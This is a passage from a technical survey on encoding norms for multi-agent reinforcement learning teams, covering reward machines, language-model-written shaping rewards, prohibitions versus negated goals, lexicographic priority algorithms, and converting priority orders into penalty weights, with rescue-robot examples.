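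The Boolean language for individual agents and the extension of GOLeMM to centralised training with decentralised execution were both still in progress in 2026. Rosen's summary of the project, which ranks the task below all the norms, includes no experiments on either.

Writing a separate expression for each robot also limits what a designer can require. If both robots have the task Exit, they may leave by the same door or by different doors. No pair of separate expressions can require different doors while leaving the choice open, because any pair that allows west–east and east–west also allows west–west. The designer would have to assign a door to each robot or write the task over joint end states. Three robots with four possible end places have $4^3 = 64$ joint end states, and each additional robot multiplies that number by four.

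### Tasks with stages

A reward machine can specify the order of events, which a set of end states cannot. It is an automaton like the one for the casualty norm, except that its states are stages of the task and it outputs a reward when the task is complete. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues give an example with three agents. Agent 1 has to reach a goal, but coloured barriers block all three agents, and each barrier opens only when someone presses the matching button. Two agents must press the red button at the same time. The team's machine outputs 1 when agent 1 reaches the goal after all the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise.

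To split the machine, the designer lists the events each agent needs to know about. An algorithm then removes all other events from that agent's copy and merges the states that the agent can no longer tell apart. This leaves three local machines:

- Agent 1 presses yellow, waits until the red button is down, and goes to the goal.
- Agent 2 waits for yellow, presses green, and stands on red until agent 3 joins it.
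- Agent 3 waits for green and stands on red until agent 2 joins it.

A careless split can change the task. If agent 1's list omits the yellow button, its local machine no longer requires anyone to press it, and agent 2 waits behind the yellow barrier forever. Neary and colleagues therefore check whether the local machines, run in parallel, allow exactly the same sequences of events and rewards as the team's machine, an equivalence called bisimilarity. If they do, and the agents confirm shared events with one another, the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its part. If the check fails, the designer can add events to the agents' lists and try again.

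Success is usually less than certain. Let $V_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ completes its part and $V$ the probability that the team of $N$ agents completes the task. Under the same conditions,

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i - (N-1)\Big\} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min_i V_i$$

If three agents each succeed 90% of the time, the team succeeds between 70% and 90% of the time. For ten such agents, the lower bound is zero.

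Because the split is sound, each agent can train alone, with a random signal replacing its teammates' part in shared events. In a task where ten agents had to meet and then go to separate places, this method quickly learned a successful joint policy, while two methods that trained the agents together learned none within the allotted steps. With only two agents, one of the joint training methods did slightly better than training alone. The approach assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own position and action, so it ignores collisions. A robot that trains alone also never meets a teammate on the stairs, so it cannot practice following the rule against blocking them.

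Neary and colleagues write the team's machine by hand. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) generate it from a formula in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\, \varphi\,U\,\psi$ means that the agents in group $A$ have a strategy that keeps $\varphi$ true until they achieve $\psi$. The designer supplies the formula and a simplified model of the environment, which has only five states for the buttons task. A program called a model checker looks for a strategy in which each agent relies only on what it can observe, and a second step turns that strategy into a team machine and local machines. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the team machine and the local machines give matching rewards as long as events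 follow the strategy, so the designer doesn't need a separate equivalence check. In their experiments, the generated machines did at least as well as handwritten ones.

The simplified model has to be small because the number of strategies to check can grow exponentially with the number of states times the number of agents, according to Alechina and Logan in *MARL with Reward Machines*. For the buttons task, the upper bound is $5^{15}$, about 30 billion, although the agents have so few choices that only 32 strategies exist. The generated machine also reflects only one strategy. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues note in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* that, for single agents, building a machine from one plan limits the learner's flexibility. For example, if the plan is to search the east wing first, a team that searches the west wing first may receive no reward for it.

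Agents can also learn reward machines from experience, as Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo show in *Learning reward machines in cooperative multi-agent tasks*. This saves the designer work, but a learned machine describes only what has earned reward so far, so a person still has to compare it with the team's intended task.

### Rewards written by a language model

A reward that arrives only when the task is complete is easy to understand but hard to learn from, because an untrained team almost never completes the task. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for useful intermediate steps, which brings back the problems of hand-tuning. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, have a language model write the shaping rewards for teams of two but do not let it change the task reward. Agent $i$ learns from

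$$r_i^{\text{train}} = \frac{r^{\text{task}}}{n} + r_i^{\text{shape}}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $r_i^{\text{shape}}$ comes from a short program with at most 12 named terms. After training, the candidate programs compete on the total task reward alone, so a program gains nothing by paying agents for useless steps.

One test environment is a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two chefs. One chef has to pass ingredients across to the other, and the team earns 20 points for each three-onion soup it delivers. The game's built-in reward shaping adds 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. Policies trained with it delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes, all invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

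Urgun and Gungor help the language model find such faults by giving it diagnostics fixed before the search. In Overcooked, the diagnostics replay recorded moments and compare an agent's reward for acting with its reward for standing still. The comparison showed that the built-in shaping favoured picking up worthless soup. The model first penalised invalid soups, which stopped them but left the team with a score of zero. It then added shared credit for placing ingredients, and the score rose to 110.7. A further revision also rewarded the supplying chef when a valid soup was collected, and the score reached 128.7.

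Urgun and Gungor then trained new policies with each reward, using five new random seeds. The other two environments were a layout with two separate kitchens and a foraging game in which both agents must pick up each item together:

| Reward used in training | Separated chefs | Two kitchens | Foraging (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Handwritten shaping | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
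| Language model with training records only | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The diagnostics gave the best average in every case, but some of the leads are uncertain. For the separated chefs, the 95% interval for the lead over handwritten shaping runs from −8.8 to 50.3. The lead over the model that was given only training records fell from 22.1 points to 4.9 when training was doubled. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once.

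The division of credit had a much clearer effect. The chefs scored 65.6 when they shared the handwritten shaping rewards equally, but only 0.4 when each reward went solely to the chef who acted, although the team's total for each event was the same. In a similar test with the selected program, the supplying chef largely stopped passing ingredients once it received no credit for them. This effect applies only to algorithms that keep a separate reward for each agent.

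Selecting shaping-reward programs by task return protects the task from badly written programs, but it does not protect norms. If hurrying through a crowded corridor raised the return, this procedure would favour a program that encouraged it. Any norm that matters must therefore be included in the selection rule or enforced some other way.

### Negated goal or prohibition?

"Reach the exit and not zone B" can be read as a single task or as a task plus a norm. In the Boolean algebra, "not zone B" is a negated goal, so the robot should not end its run there. As a prohibition, it means that the robot must stay out of zone B whatever its task is. The two readings agree as long as the west exit is open and the way there avoids zone B. They differ in three other situations, if the prohibition has strict priority over the task:

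| Situation | Negated goal | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The operator changes the task to Exit | Robot ends at the east exit, in zone B | Robot ends at the west exit |
| Someone locks the west exit | Robot ends at the east exit, in zone B | Robot ends at the charging station |
| The shortest way to the west exit crosses zone B | Robot crosses zone B | Robot goes round |

A negated goal is part of the task, so it disappears when the operator writes a new task. Negating the whole task even reverses the negated goal: NOT (Exit AND NOT Zone B) is the same as (NOT Exit) OR Zone B, which makes both places in zone B desirable. A prohibition survives these changes, but a robot sent to the storeroom can't carry out its task until somebody lifts the prohibition or adds a permission.

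*The goal is unreachable.* Suppose the robot has learned that the west exit is locked. For Exit AND NOT Zone B, the other places have values of −0.4 (east exit), −0.5 (charging station) and −0.6 (storeroom). Waiting gives a reward of −0.1 per step indefinitely, so the robot goes to the east exit, the nearest of three equally unwanted places. The designer can't make zone B worse than the charging station, because the algebra allows only two end rewards. With the method of Varricchione and colleagues, if the simplified model includes the lock, the model checker would find no strategy and produce no machine, so the designer would learn of the problem before training.

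Suppose the shortest route to the west exit crosses zone B and takes eight moves, while the route around it takes 12. The shorter route is worth 1.2 and the longer one 0.8, so the robot crosses zone B. No combination of end states can prevent this, because all tasks share the same rewards along the way.

A designer can extend the negated goal to cover the route by adding a record of broken constraints to the robot's state. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe this technique as part of Skill Machines, an extension of the algebra to tasks with several stages. The task becomes "end at an exit with no breach on record". The short route is then worth −0.9, and the long one is still worth 0.8. But the record is permanent, so a robot that has already broken the rule has no reason to limit the breach, as with the strict formula for the staircase.

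The formula "not in zone B until at the exit" has the same weakness. After a breach, the machine that Varricchione and colleagues generate enters an error state and outputs zero from then on. The formula also has a loophole. It doesn't require the robot to be outside zone B at the moment it reaches the exit, so the robot may use the east exit if that exit is just inside the zone's boundary. A separate prohibition that penalizes every step in zone B still gives the robot a reason to leave after a breach.

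The right reading depends on why the operator mentioned zone B. If the ambulances are waiting on the other side of the building, a negated goal is enough, and a robot that takes a shortcut through zone B does no harm. If zone B has a gas leak, the instruction should be a prohibition on the whole team. A negated goal in robot 1's expression would still allow robot 2 to drive in.

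## Putting norms strictly before the task

When no plan is certain to obey the prohibition on zone B, a designer who wants the prohibition to outrank the task has to define "outrank". Strict priority defines it with a lexicographic order, which ranks the norms one above another and puts the task last.

### The lexicographic order

A dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. A lexicographic order ranks joint policies the same way. Let $J_1, \dots, J_{m-1}$ be the expected number of violations of each norm, most important first, with a minus sign so that higher is better. Let $J_m$ be the task objective. Starting from the set $\Pi_0$ of all joint policies, each level keeps only the policies that do best on its objective:

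$$\Pi_i = \Big\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} \;\Big|\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon_i \Big\}$$

The slack $\varepsilon_i$ is the amount by which a policy may fall short of the best value and still pass level $i$. With no slack, the order is strict. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives this definition for a single agent, and it applies unchanged to joint policies.

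Suppose a rescue team must never injure anyone (norm 1) and must not block a staircase (norm 2), and has three joint policies to choose from:

| Joint policy | Expected violations of norm 1 | Expected violations of norm 2 | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |

The strict order selects A regardless of task reward, because norm 1 eliminates C and norm 2 eliminates B. With a slack of 0.01 on norm 1, all three policies pass the first level, A and C pass the second, and the method selects C for its higher task reward.

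Slack limits violations but doesn't weigh them against task reward. C would still be chosen if its task reward were only 2.1, although the extra 0.1 points would then come with one injury in a hundred runs. A policy with 0.011 expected injuries would be rejected even if it earned 1,000 points.

Slack also makes the team's choice depend on policies it would not use. Suppose three policies have expected injuries of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and task rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With a slack of 0.01, the team chooses the second policy. If the first becomes impossible, the lowest achievable number of expected injuries rises to 0.01, which brings the third policy within the slack. The team then switches to the third policy, which doubles the expected injuries.

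A threshold avoids this because it is an absolute level. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey, where "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" is a slack and "within 30 minutes" is a threshold. In a thresholded order, all values at or above the threshold count as equal, but below it higher values are still better. If no policy reaches the threshold, the policies that come closest therefore rank highest.

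### Filtering the actions

Lexicographic methods are older than modern reinforcement learning. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) traces them to work by Mitten in 1974 and Sobel in 1975 on planning with ranked outcomes. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought the idea to learning agents in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). In 2011, Vamplew and colleagues simplified their method into what is now known as thresholded lexicographic Q-learning.

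The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective. In each state, it first discards the actions whose value for the top objective is below the threshold. If no action reaches the threshold, it keeps those with the highest value. It then filters the remaining actions by the second objective, and so on. The last objective has no threshold, so the agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest value for that objective.

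Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used this method with all the norms combined into one top-ranked objective. A theorem prover checked whether the norms forbade the agent's action, and the agent received a penalty if they did. The method worked whatever the size of the penalty. This is an advantage of ranking objectives, because doubling every penalty doesn't change which actions comply best with the norms.

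The value-based algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* replaces the thresholds with a small tolerance $\tau$. At each step the agent does the following:

1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it tries a random action.
2. Otherwise, it starts with all actions, finds the highest value of $Q_1$ among them, and drops every action more than $\tau$ below it.
3. It repeats this with $Q_2$, $Q_3$ and so on, each time using only the actions that are left.
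4. It picks at random among the survivors and updates every table.

The update is ordinary Q-learning with one change:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_i(s')$ contains only the actions that remain in the next state $s'$ after all the levels above $i$ have been applied. Without this restriction, the task values would include rewards from shortcuts that the norms forbid.

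Suppose the team in the three-policy example makes a single decision, choosing joint action A, B or C. It chooses A with a tolerance of 0.001 but C with a tolerance of 0.02, because at 0.02 the filter for norm 1 no longer distinguishes 0.01 injuries from none.

The algorithm provably converges to a strictly lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The sets of states and actions are finite.
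- The rewards are bounded.
- Future rewards are discounted, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because the designer rarely knows the smallest gap in advance. Read literally, it also excludes exact ties, where the gap is zero, but the lower objectives matter only when there are ties. The condition makes sense if it refers to the smallest nonzero gap.

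A weaker guarantee holds for any tolerance $\tau$. On each of the top two objectives, the final policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a shortfall of 0.01, which is the whole difference between A and C on norm 1. There is no such bound for a third norm.

The proofs concern a single agent that sees the full state, but they also cover a team run by one central learner. For a team, the list of actions to filter grows quickly with team size. Four robots with five actions each have $5^4 = 625$ joint actions. The learner also has to break the norms many times as it explores, so it should be trained in a simulator.

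### Policy gradients with priorities

An agent can't filter a list of actions if its actions are continuous, like a steering angle. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore includes a second family of algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. Let $K_i(\theta)$ be the training objective for level $i$, and let $k_j$ be the value that a higher level $j$ has already reached. The algorithm increases $K_i$ while keeping each $K_j$ at or above $k_j - \tau$. To do this it looks for a balance point of

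$$L_i(\theta, \lambda) = K_i(\theta) + \sum_{j<i} \lambda_j\big(K_j(\theta) - k_j + \tau\big)$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. It grows when $K_j$ drops below its limit and otherwise shrinks towards zero. Training the levels one after another would be slow, so the algorithm trains them together and gives lower levels much smaller learning rates. The task is then learned so slowly that the norms have almost settled before it changes much.

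These algorithms are only as reliable as the single-objective methods they extend. The version based on an actor-critic method converges to a local lexicographic optimum, where no small change improves the policy, but the policy may still violate the highest-priority norm often. The version based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, gets close to a global optimum, but the proof requires demanding conditions, including very wide neural networks.

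The experiments, all with single agents, show that algorithms can fall far short of the ranking in practice. In one, a car had to cross a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked above arriving. Every algorithm collided about as often as a driver acting at random, yet the arrival reward still rose. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes this as failing gracefully. It is a bad way for a safety norm to fail, because an engineer who looked only at the reward curve would think the car was improving.

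*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) enforces the ranking on each update to the policy. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. The algorithm looks for the direction $d$ that is closest to the lowest-ranked objective's gradient while satisfying $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$ for every higher-ranked objective. For example, if a norm has gradient $(1, 0)$ and the task has $(-1, 1)$, following the task gradient would lower the norm's value. The closest permitted direction is $(0, 1)$, which improves the task and, to a first approximation, leaves the norm's value unchanged.

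Qiu and colleagues found that this rule was not enough. Their agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. Without a further component, it collected more reward for the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. Two earlier lexicographic methods, including the PPO version described above, failed in the same way. They attributed this to early training data that concentrated on the goal and gave poor estimates for the higher-priority objectives.

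To fix this, they draw a number $N$ at random before each update and train only on the top $N$ objectives, which gives every level a turn. With this schedule, the agent completed all three subtasks. The tests used one simple two-dimensional environment and ten random seeds.

### Why thresholds break Q-learning

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This assumes that the best action from a given state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, which isn't true when a threshold applies to the total reward over a whole run.

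Suppose the team may block at most one staircase per run, and its route passes two staircases where blocking saves time. At the first, it learns to block that staircase and leave the second clear. At the second, the Q-values count only future violations, so blocking counts as one violation, which the threshold allows, and the team blocks both. The right action depends on whether the team has already used its allowance, but the state doesn't contain that information. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with first demonstrating this type of failure. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues study the related problems that arise when rewards or transitions are random, so that the remaining allowance also depends on chance.

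Slack causes trouble when an agent applies it again in every state. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, an agent in a small maze has two objectives, reaching a goal and, with lower priority, avoiding bad tiles. The top objective has the same form as an achievement obligation, such as getting a medic to a casualty. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while the detour takes four. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value at the start is 0.9 for the direct route and $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for the detour. The agent therefore takes the detour only if the slack is at least 0.171.

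On the last tile before the goal, the agent can step in, for a value of 1, or bump into the wall and step in one move later, for 0.9. Only a slack below 0.1 forces it to step in. No single slack meets both requirements. With a slack of 0.171, the agent may bump into the wall forever, because each bump appears to lose only 0.1, assuming the agent steps in on the next move. Tercan and Prabhu show that one slack can work throughout this maze only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, much lower than designers normally use.

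A fixed threshold doesn't help. If future rewards are discounted and the threshold is the full value of 1, only the final move reaches it. On every other move the agent considers only the top objective, so it crosses the bad tile. Without discounting, every move has a value of 1 because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it has no reason ever to go there.

*Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* introduced slack into this kind of problem, with a proof that planning converges when the slacks are small enough. Tercan and Prabhu object that slacks this small usually can't express what a user wants.

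### Repairing the thresholds

One repair is to add the missing information to the state. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver with a fixed budget for tolls. If the state includes the money left as well as the city, ordinary Q-learning can find the best trip within the budget. The rescue team's state could likewise include a count of blocked staircases, much as a norm's automaton keeps track of an open duty. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a general version of the Bellman equation that keeps track of the time and the reward accumulated so far. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) similarly includes the worst cost so far in the state, for planning when the top objective is the worst single cost instead of the total. This would suit a norm about how serious the worst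 violation may be.

With several thresholds, the learner must also determine how many it can meet at once. It could add them one at a time in order of importance until the problem becomes impossible, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that, during learning, an impossible problem is hard to distinguish from one that is taking a long time to solve.

Their main proposal, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, adjusts the policy directly instead of using the Bellman equation. It works on the most important objective that is still below its threshold. Like the later method of Qiu and colleagues, it changes the update to avoid damaging higher-priority objectives. It also adds a safety margin by requiring the update to lie within $90^\circ - \Delta$ of each of those objectives' gradients, where the designer chooses $\Delta$. Without the margin, an update of any real size could lower a norm's value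 even at a right angle to its gradient, just as walking at a right angle to the slope of a rounded hill leads slightly downhill.

In a maze where the top objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 out of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of test episodes. When the top objective was to reach the goal, as in the example above, 4 out of 10 runs did. These are hard cases for thresholded Q-learning, but a designer could not rely on a method that fails in most runs on a small maze. Performance was also sensitive to $\Delta$. The supporting proof requires each objective to be concave in the policy's parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks.

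Nearly all of this work concerns single agents. Tercan and Prabhu mention one multi-agent study, by Hayes, Howley and Mannion in 2020, that adjusted the thresholds during training because there were too many to set.

### What strict priority assumes

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines what a designer must accept if some values should never be traded for others. The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty has four axioms, and anyone who accepts all four acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. One of them, continuity, states that if you prefer $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who rejects continuity but keeps the other three compares lists of numbers lexicographically, so a later number matters only when all earlier ones are tied.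 Strict priority is therefore coherent and requires giving up only continuity.

Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First, which ranks any prospect with a chance of disaster, however small, below every prospect with none. An agent that accepts the axiom first compares the probabilities of staying safe and considers reward only when they are equal. A one-in-a-billion chance of injury would therefore outweigh any number of completed tasks. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives nobody would trade may be uncommon in practice.

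Their model also leaves out everything that happens after a disaster, so a team that has injured one person has no reason to avoid injuring a second. The strict formula for the staircase has the same problem. Ranking policies by the expected number of violations, as in the three-policy example, still gives the team a reason to avoid the second injury.

The strict order has a practical advantage over constraints on expected violations. For finite problems with discounting, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one fixed policy, with a definite action in each state, is optimal from every starting point, so an inspector could check it state by state. An agent that maximises reward under a constraint on expected violations may have to choose actions at random, and its best policy may depend on where it starts.

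*The designer knows the order.* Ranking objectives is usually easier than giving them weights. Most people can make and check a judgement such as "injuries matter more than blocked stairs". *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) makes this argument for a different problem, finding changes to a case that would alter a classifier's decision. However, only two of its four objectives had a natural order, so the experiments used two different rankings. A norm base for a rescue team would have many more items to rank. Qiu and colleagues describe the fixed order as a limitation of their method, since priorities can change.

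*Lower objectives matter only if policies often tie on the higher ones.* Gábor and colleagues thought their method most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and one wants the best of them by another criterion. How often policies tie depends on the norm. If robots move predictably, many joint policies never block a staircase, and the task reward determines which of them is chosen. But if every metre driven near people adds a little risk, two policies almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the task reward rarely affects the choice.

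Limited data also create false ties. Suppose C injures one person in 1% of runs and nobody in the rest. In 100 test runs, it has a 37% chance of causing no injuries ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), which would make it look exactly as safe as A. The strict order would then choose C for its higher task reward. It takes about 300 runs without an injury to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A strict order applied to estimates can therefore miss real differences in safety, and the size of the differences it can miss depends on how much testing the designer has done.

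### The car that never leaves the garage

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that puts this norm strictly before its task stays in the garage, where there is no such risk, whatever the passenger wants.

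Under a strict ordering, lower norms lose their force, just as the task does. If the rescue team's top norm is never to injure anyone and its second is to reach casualties in time, a tiny risk of injuring someone on the way is enough to keep the robots in their depot while people wait for help. The value-based learner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* may have behaved like this. It had to cross a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes moved it off course 10% of the time. It was the safest of all the algorithms but never earned any reward. It may have learned that moving was too risky, or failed to learn the way to the goal.

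A defender of strict priority could reply that the norm is badly written. Asimov's First Law forbids harm through inaction as well as action. If the top norm counted casualties left without help as well as people the robots injure, staying in the depot would no longer be the safest policy. This works for an ambulance but not for a taxi, because nobody is harmed if a taxi trip doesn't happen. For the taxi, the designer could replace "never collide" with rules that the car can be sure of keeping, such as a speed limit near pedestrians. Many policies would then comply fully, and the task objective would decide between them. However, the rules would no longer favor compliant policies with a lower risk of collision, so the designer would have to limit that risk in some other way.

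Allowing some slack on the top norm also lets the car leave the garage. Regulators and passengers can at least discuss a slack of one collision in 10,000 trips, which they can't do with a reward weight. But the car may use the whole allowance for a trivial gain, such as arriving a second earlier.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler propose a weakened order that requires a larger gain for a larger risk. They score each trained policy by

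$$\zeta = \frac{\text{task reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} \times \big(\text{share of possible violations of norm } i \text{ avoided}\big)$$

Here $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and the designer chooses the base $b$. As $b$ grows, the score approaches the strict order. In the three-policy example, suppose that each norm can be violated at most once per run, that the highest possible reward is 10, and that norm 1 has rank 2 and norm 2 has rank 1:

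| Joint policy | Score with $b = 5$ | Score with $b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.20 | **110.20** |
| B | 25.80 | 100.80 |
| C | **30.75** | 110.00 |

The choice changes from C to A when $b$ reaches about 8.9. With $b = 5$, C is chosen only if its task reward is above 4.5, whereas with a slack of 0.01 a reward slightly above A's 2 was enough. In the Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, a smaller $b$ greatly improved compliance with the lower norm and slightly reduced compliance with the higher one.

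Under the weakened order, task reward can outweigh a violation, which the original order ruled out. The weakened order also requires a number, $b$, that few people could choose by thinking about injuries and staircases. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler set $b$ to 10 and then examined how other values would change the selected policy.

### Norms of equal rank

Some norms have no natural order. Suppose the team has a duty to reach casualty X before the alarm and an identical duty to reach casualty Y. If the designer ranks X first just to complete the list, this arbitrary choice gives X absolute priority over Y. The team will then choose a plan with a 51% chance of reaching X in time and no chance of reaching Y over one with a 50% chance of reaching X and a 90% chance of reaching Y.

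The weakened order lets norms share a rank by giving them the same $w(i)$, and a strict order can do the same by adding up their violations. The first plan then has $0.49 + 1 = 1.49$ expected failures and the second has $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$, so the team chooses the second. Norms that share a rank can be traded against each other one for one, while everything below them still matters only for breaking ties. This is reasonable for two casualties, but less so for "do not injure anyone" and "do not damage the building", which a designer might rank together only because both seem important.

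Giving two duties the same rank doesn't resolve a true dilemma between them. If the only medic can reach X or Y but not both, each choice leaves one duty unfulfilled, so the totals are equal and the decision passes to the next level, which may be the task reward. If the route to Y also passes a small fire worth one more point, the team then leaves X behind for that point. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to put another rule between the duties and the task, such as a random draw or a call to a human operator.

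Logicians often handle conflicts between norms differently. In Neufeld's 2022 system, a priority relation decides which of two conflicting rules applies, and the weaker one creates no obligation. A car that turns right at a red light under a valid exception therefore hasn't violated anything. A lexicographic order leaves both norms in force and counts the lower one as violated. This difference matters for contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when another norm is violated. A team that breaks its promise to Y in order to save X may still be obliged to call for outside help for Y, but only if the broken promise counts as a violation.

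When every action violates some norm, the supervisor used with Neufeld's theorem prover can score each action by how much of the rulebook it violates and recommend the one that violates least. This always produces a recommendation, but the choice depends on how the designer divided the rules into norms, since a duty written as three norms could count three times as much as the same duty written as one.

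## Turning a priority order into reward weights

Most reinforcement-learning software maximises a single number, so a learner that ranks its objectives needs special algorithms. A designer can avoid these by subtracting a penalty from the task reward for each violation and making the penalties so large that no gain on the task makes up for them. Combining several objectives into one number is called scalarisation. If the norms are ranked, the designer can try to calculate the penalties instead of tuning them by hand.

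### How large the penalties must be

In the three-policy example, let $w_1$ be the penalty for an injury and $w_2$ the penalty for a blocked staircase. The expected rewards are then:

| Joint policy | Task reward minus penalties |
|---|---|
| A (no violations) | $2$ |
| B (blocks one staircase) | $8 - w_2$ |
| C (injures someone in 1% of runs) | $10 - 0.01\,w_1$ |

The strict order selects A. The weighted reward does so only if $w_2$ is above 6 and $w_1$ is above 800. The penalty for an injury has to be so high because C rarely injures anyone. C earns 8 points more than A on average and injures someone in one run out of a hundred, so the penalty for one injury must exceed the 800 extra points C earns on average over a hundred runs.

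The two thresholds depend on the task. If every rescue counted double, they would rise to 12 and 1,600, so a designer who changes the task has to recalculate the penalties even if the norms and their ranking stay the same. The ratio between the thresholds also doesn't mean that an injury is 133 times as bad as a blocked staircase.

Large enough penalties exist for any finite list of policies. Compare the best policy with one that breaks the norms more, and find the highest-ranked norm on which the two differ. The worse policy has more violations of that norm, by at least some smallest gap $\delta_i$, and it can gain only a limited amount on the lower norms and the task. The designer can set the penalties from the lowest norm upwards so that each one satisfies

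$$w_i\,\delta_i > T + \sum_{j \text{ below } i} w_j D_j$$

Here $T$ is the largest difference in task reward between any two policies, and $D_j$ is the largest difference in violations of norm $j$. In the example, the formula gives $w_2 > 8$ and $w_1 > 800 + 100\,w_2$, so $w_1$ must be above 1,600. These penalties are larger than necessary for A to win because the formula allows for the worst case.

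A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which choose a fixed action in each state. Randomising can't improve on the best of these, because a randomised policy's expected reward is an average of their expected rewards. But with 100 states and five actions there are $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$, which is too many to find the smallest gap by listing them.

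When the objectives are linear over a bounded region with flat sides, there is always a finite number $M$ such that maximising the first objective, plus $1/M$ times the second, plus $1/M^2$ times the third and so on, gives the lexicographic optimum. Sherali and Soyster proved the general result for linear problems in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), and Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev state this version in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*. The argument for a finite list applies because a linear score is highest at a corner of the region, and there are finitely many corners.

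Cococcioni and colleagues point out that finding $M$ can take longer than solving the ranked problem directly, one objective at a time. They replace $M$ with an infinite number and adapt the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to compute with it. This removes the search for $M$ but requires special arithmetic that reinforcement-learning libraries don't have.

If the region has curved sides, even an enormous finite penalty may not reproduce the strict order. Suppose a robot chooses its speed $v$ near people, between 0 and 1. It earns $10v$ points and causes $v^2/100$ injuries per run. Under the strict order, it stands still. With a penalty of $w$ points per injury, where $w$ is at least 500, its best speed is $500/w$. That is 0.5 for a penalty of 1,000 and 0.005 for a penalty of 100,000, so the robot still moves under any finite penalty. A designer who worries that a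 strict order would stop the robot from doing its task may even prefer this.

### The best policy and the whole ranking

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no single reward can express a lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases. The paper studies one agent and requires the reward to rank all policies, including randomised ones, exactly as the strict order does. Its result looks like the opposite of Sherali and Soyster's, but theirs requires only that the right policy comes first.

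With $w_1 = 801$ and $w_2 = 50$, policy A scores 2, C scores 1.99 and B scores −42. These penalties put A first but rank C above B. The strict order ranks B above C because B never injures anyone. Changing the penalties to $w_1 = 1{,}000$ and $w_2 = 7$ corrects this, giving scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

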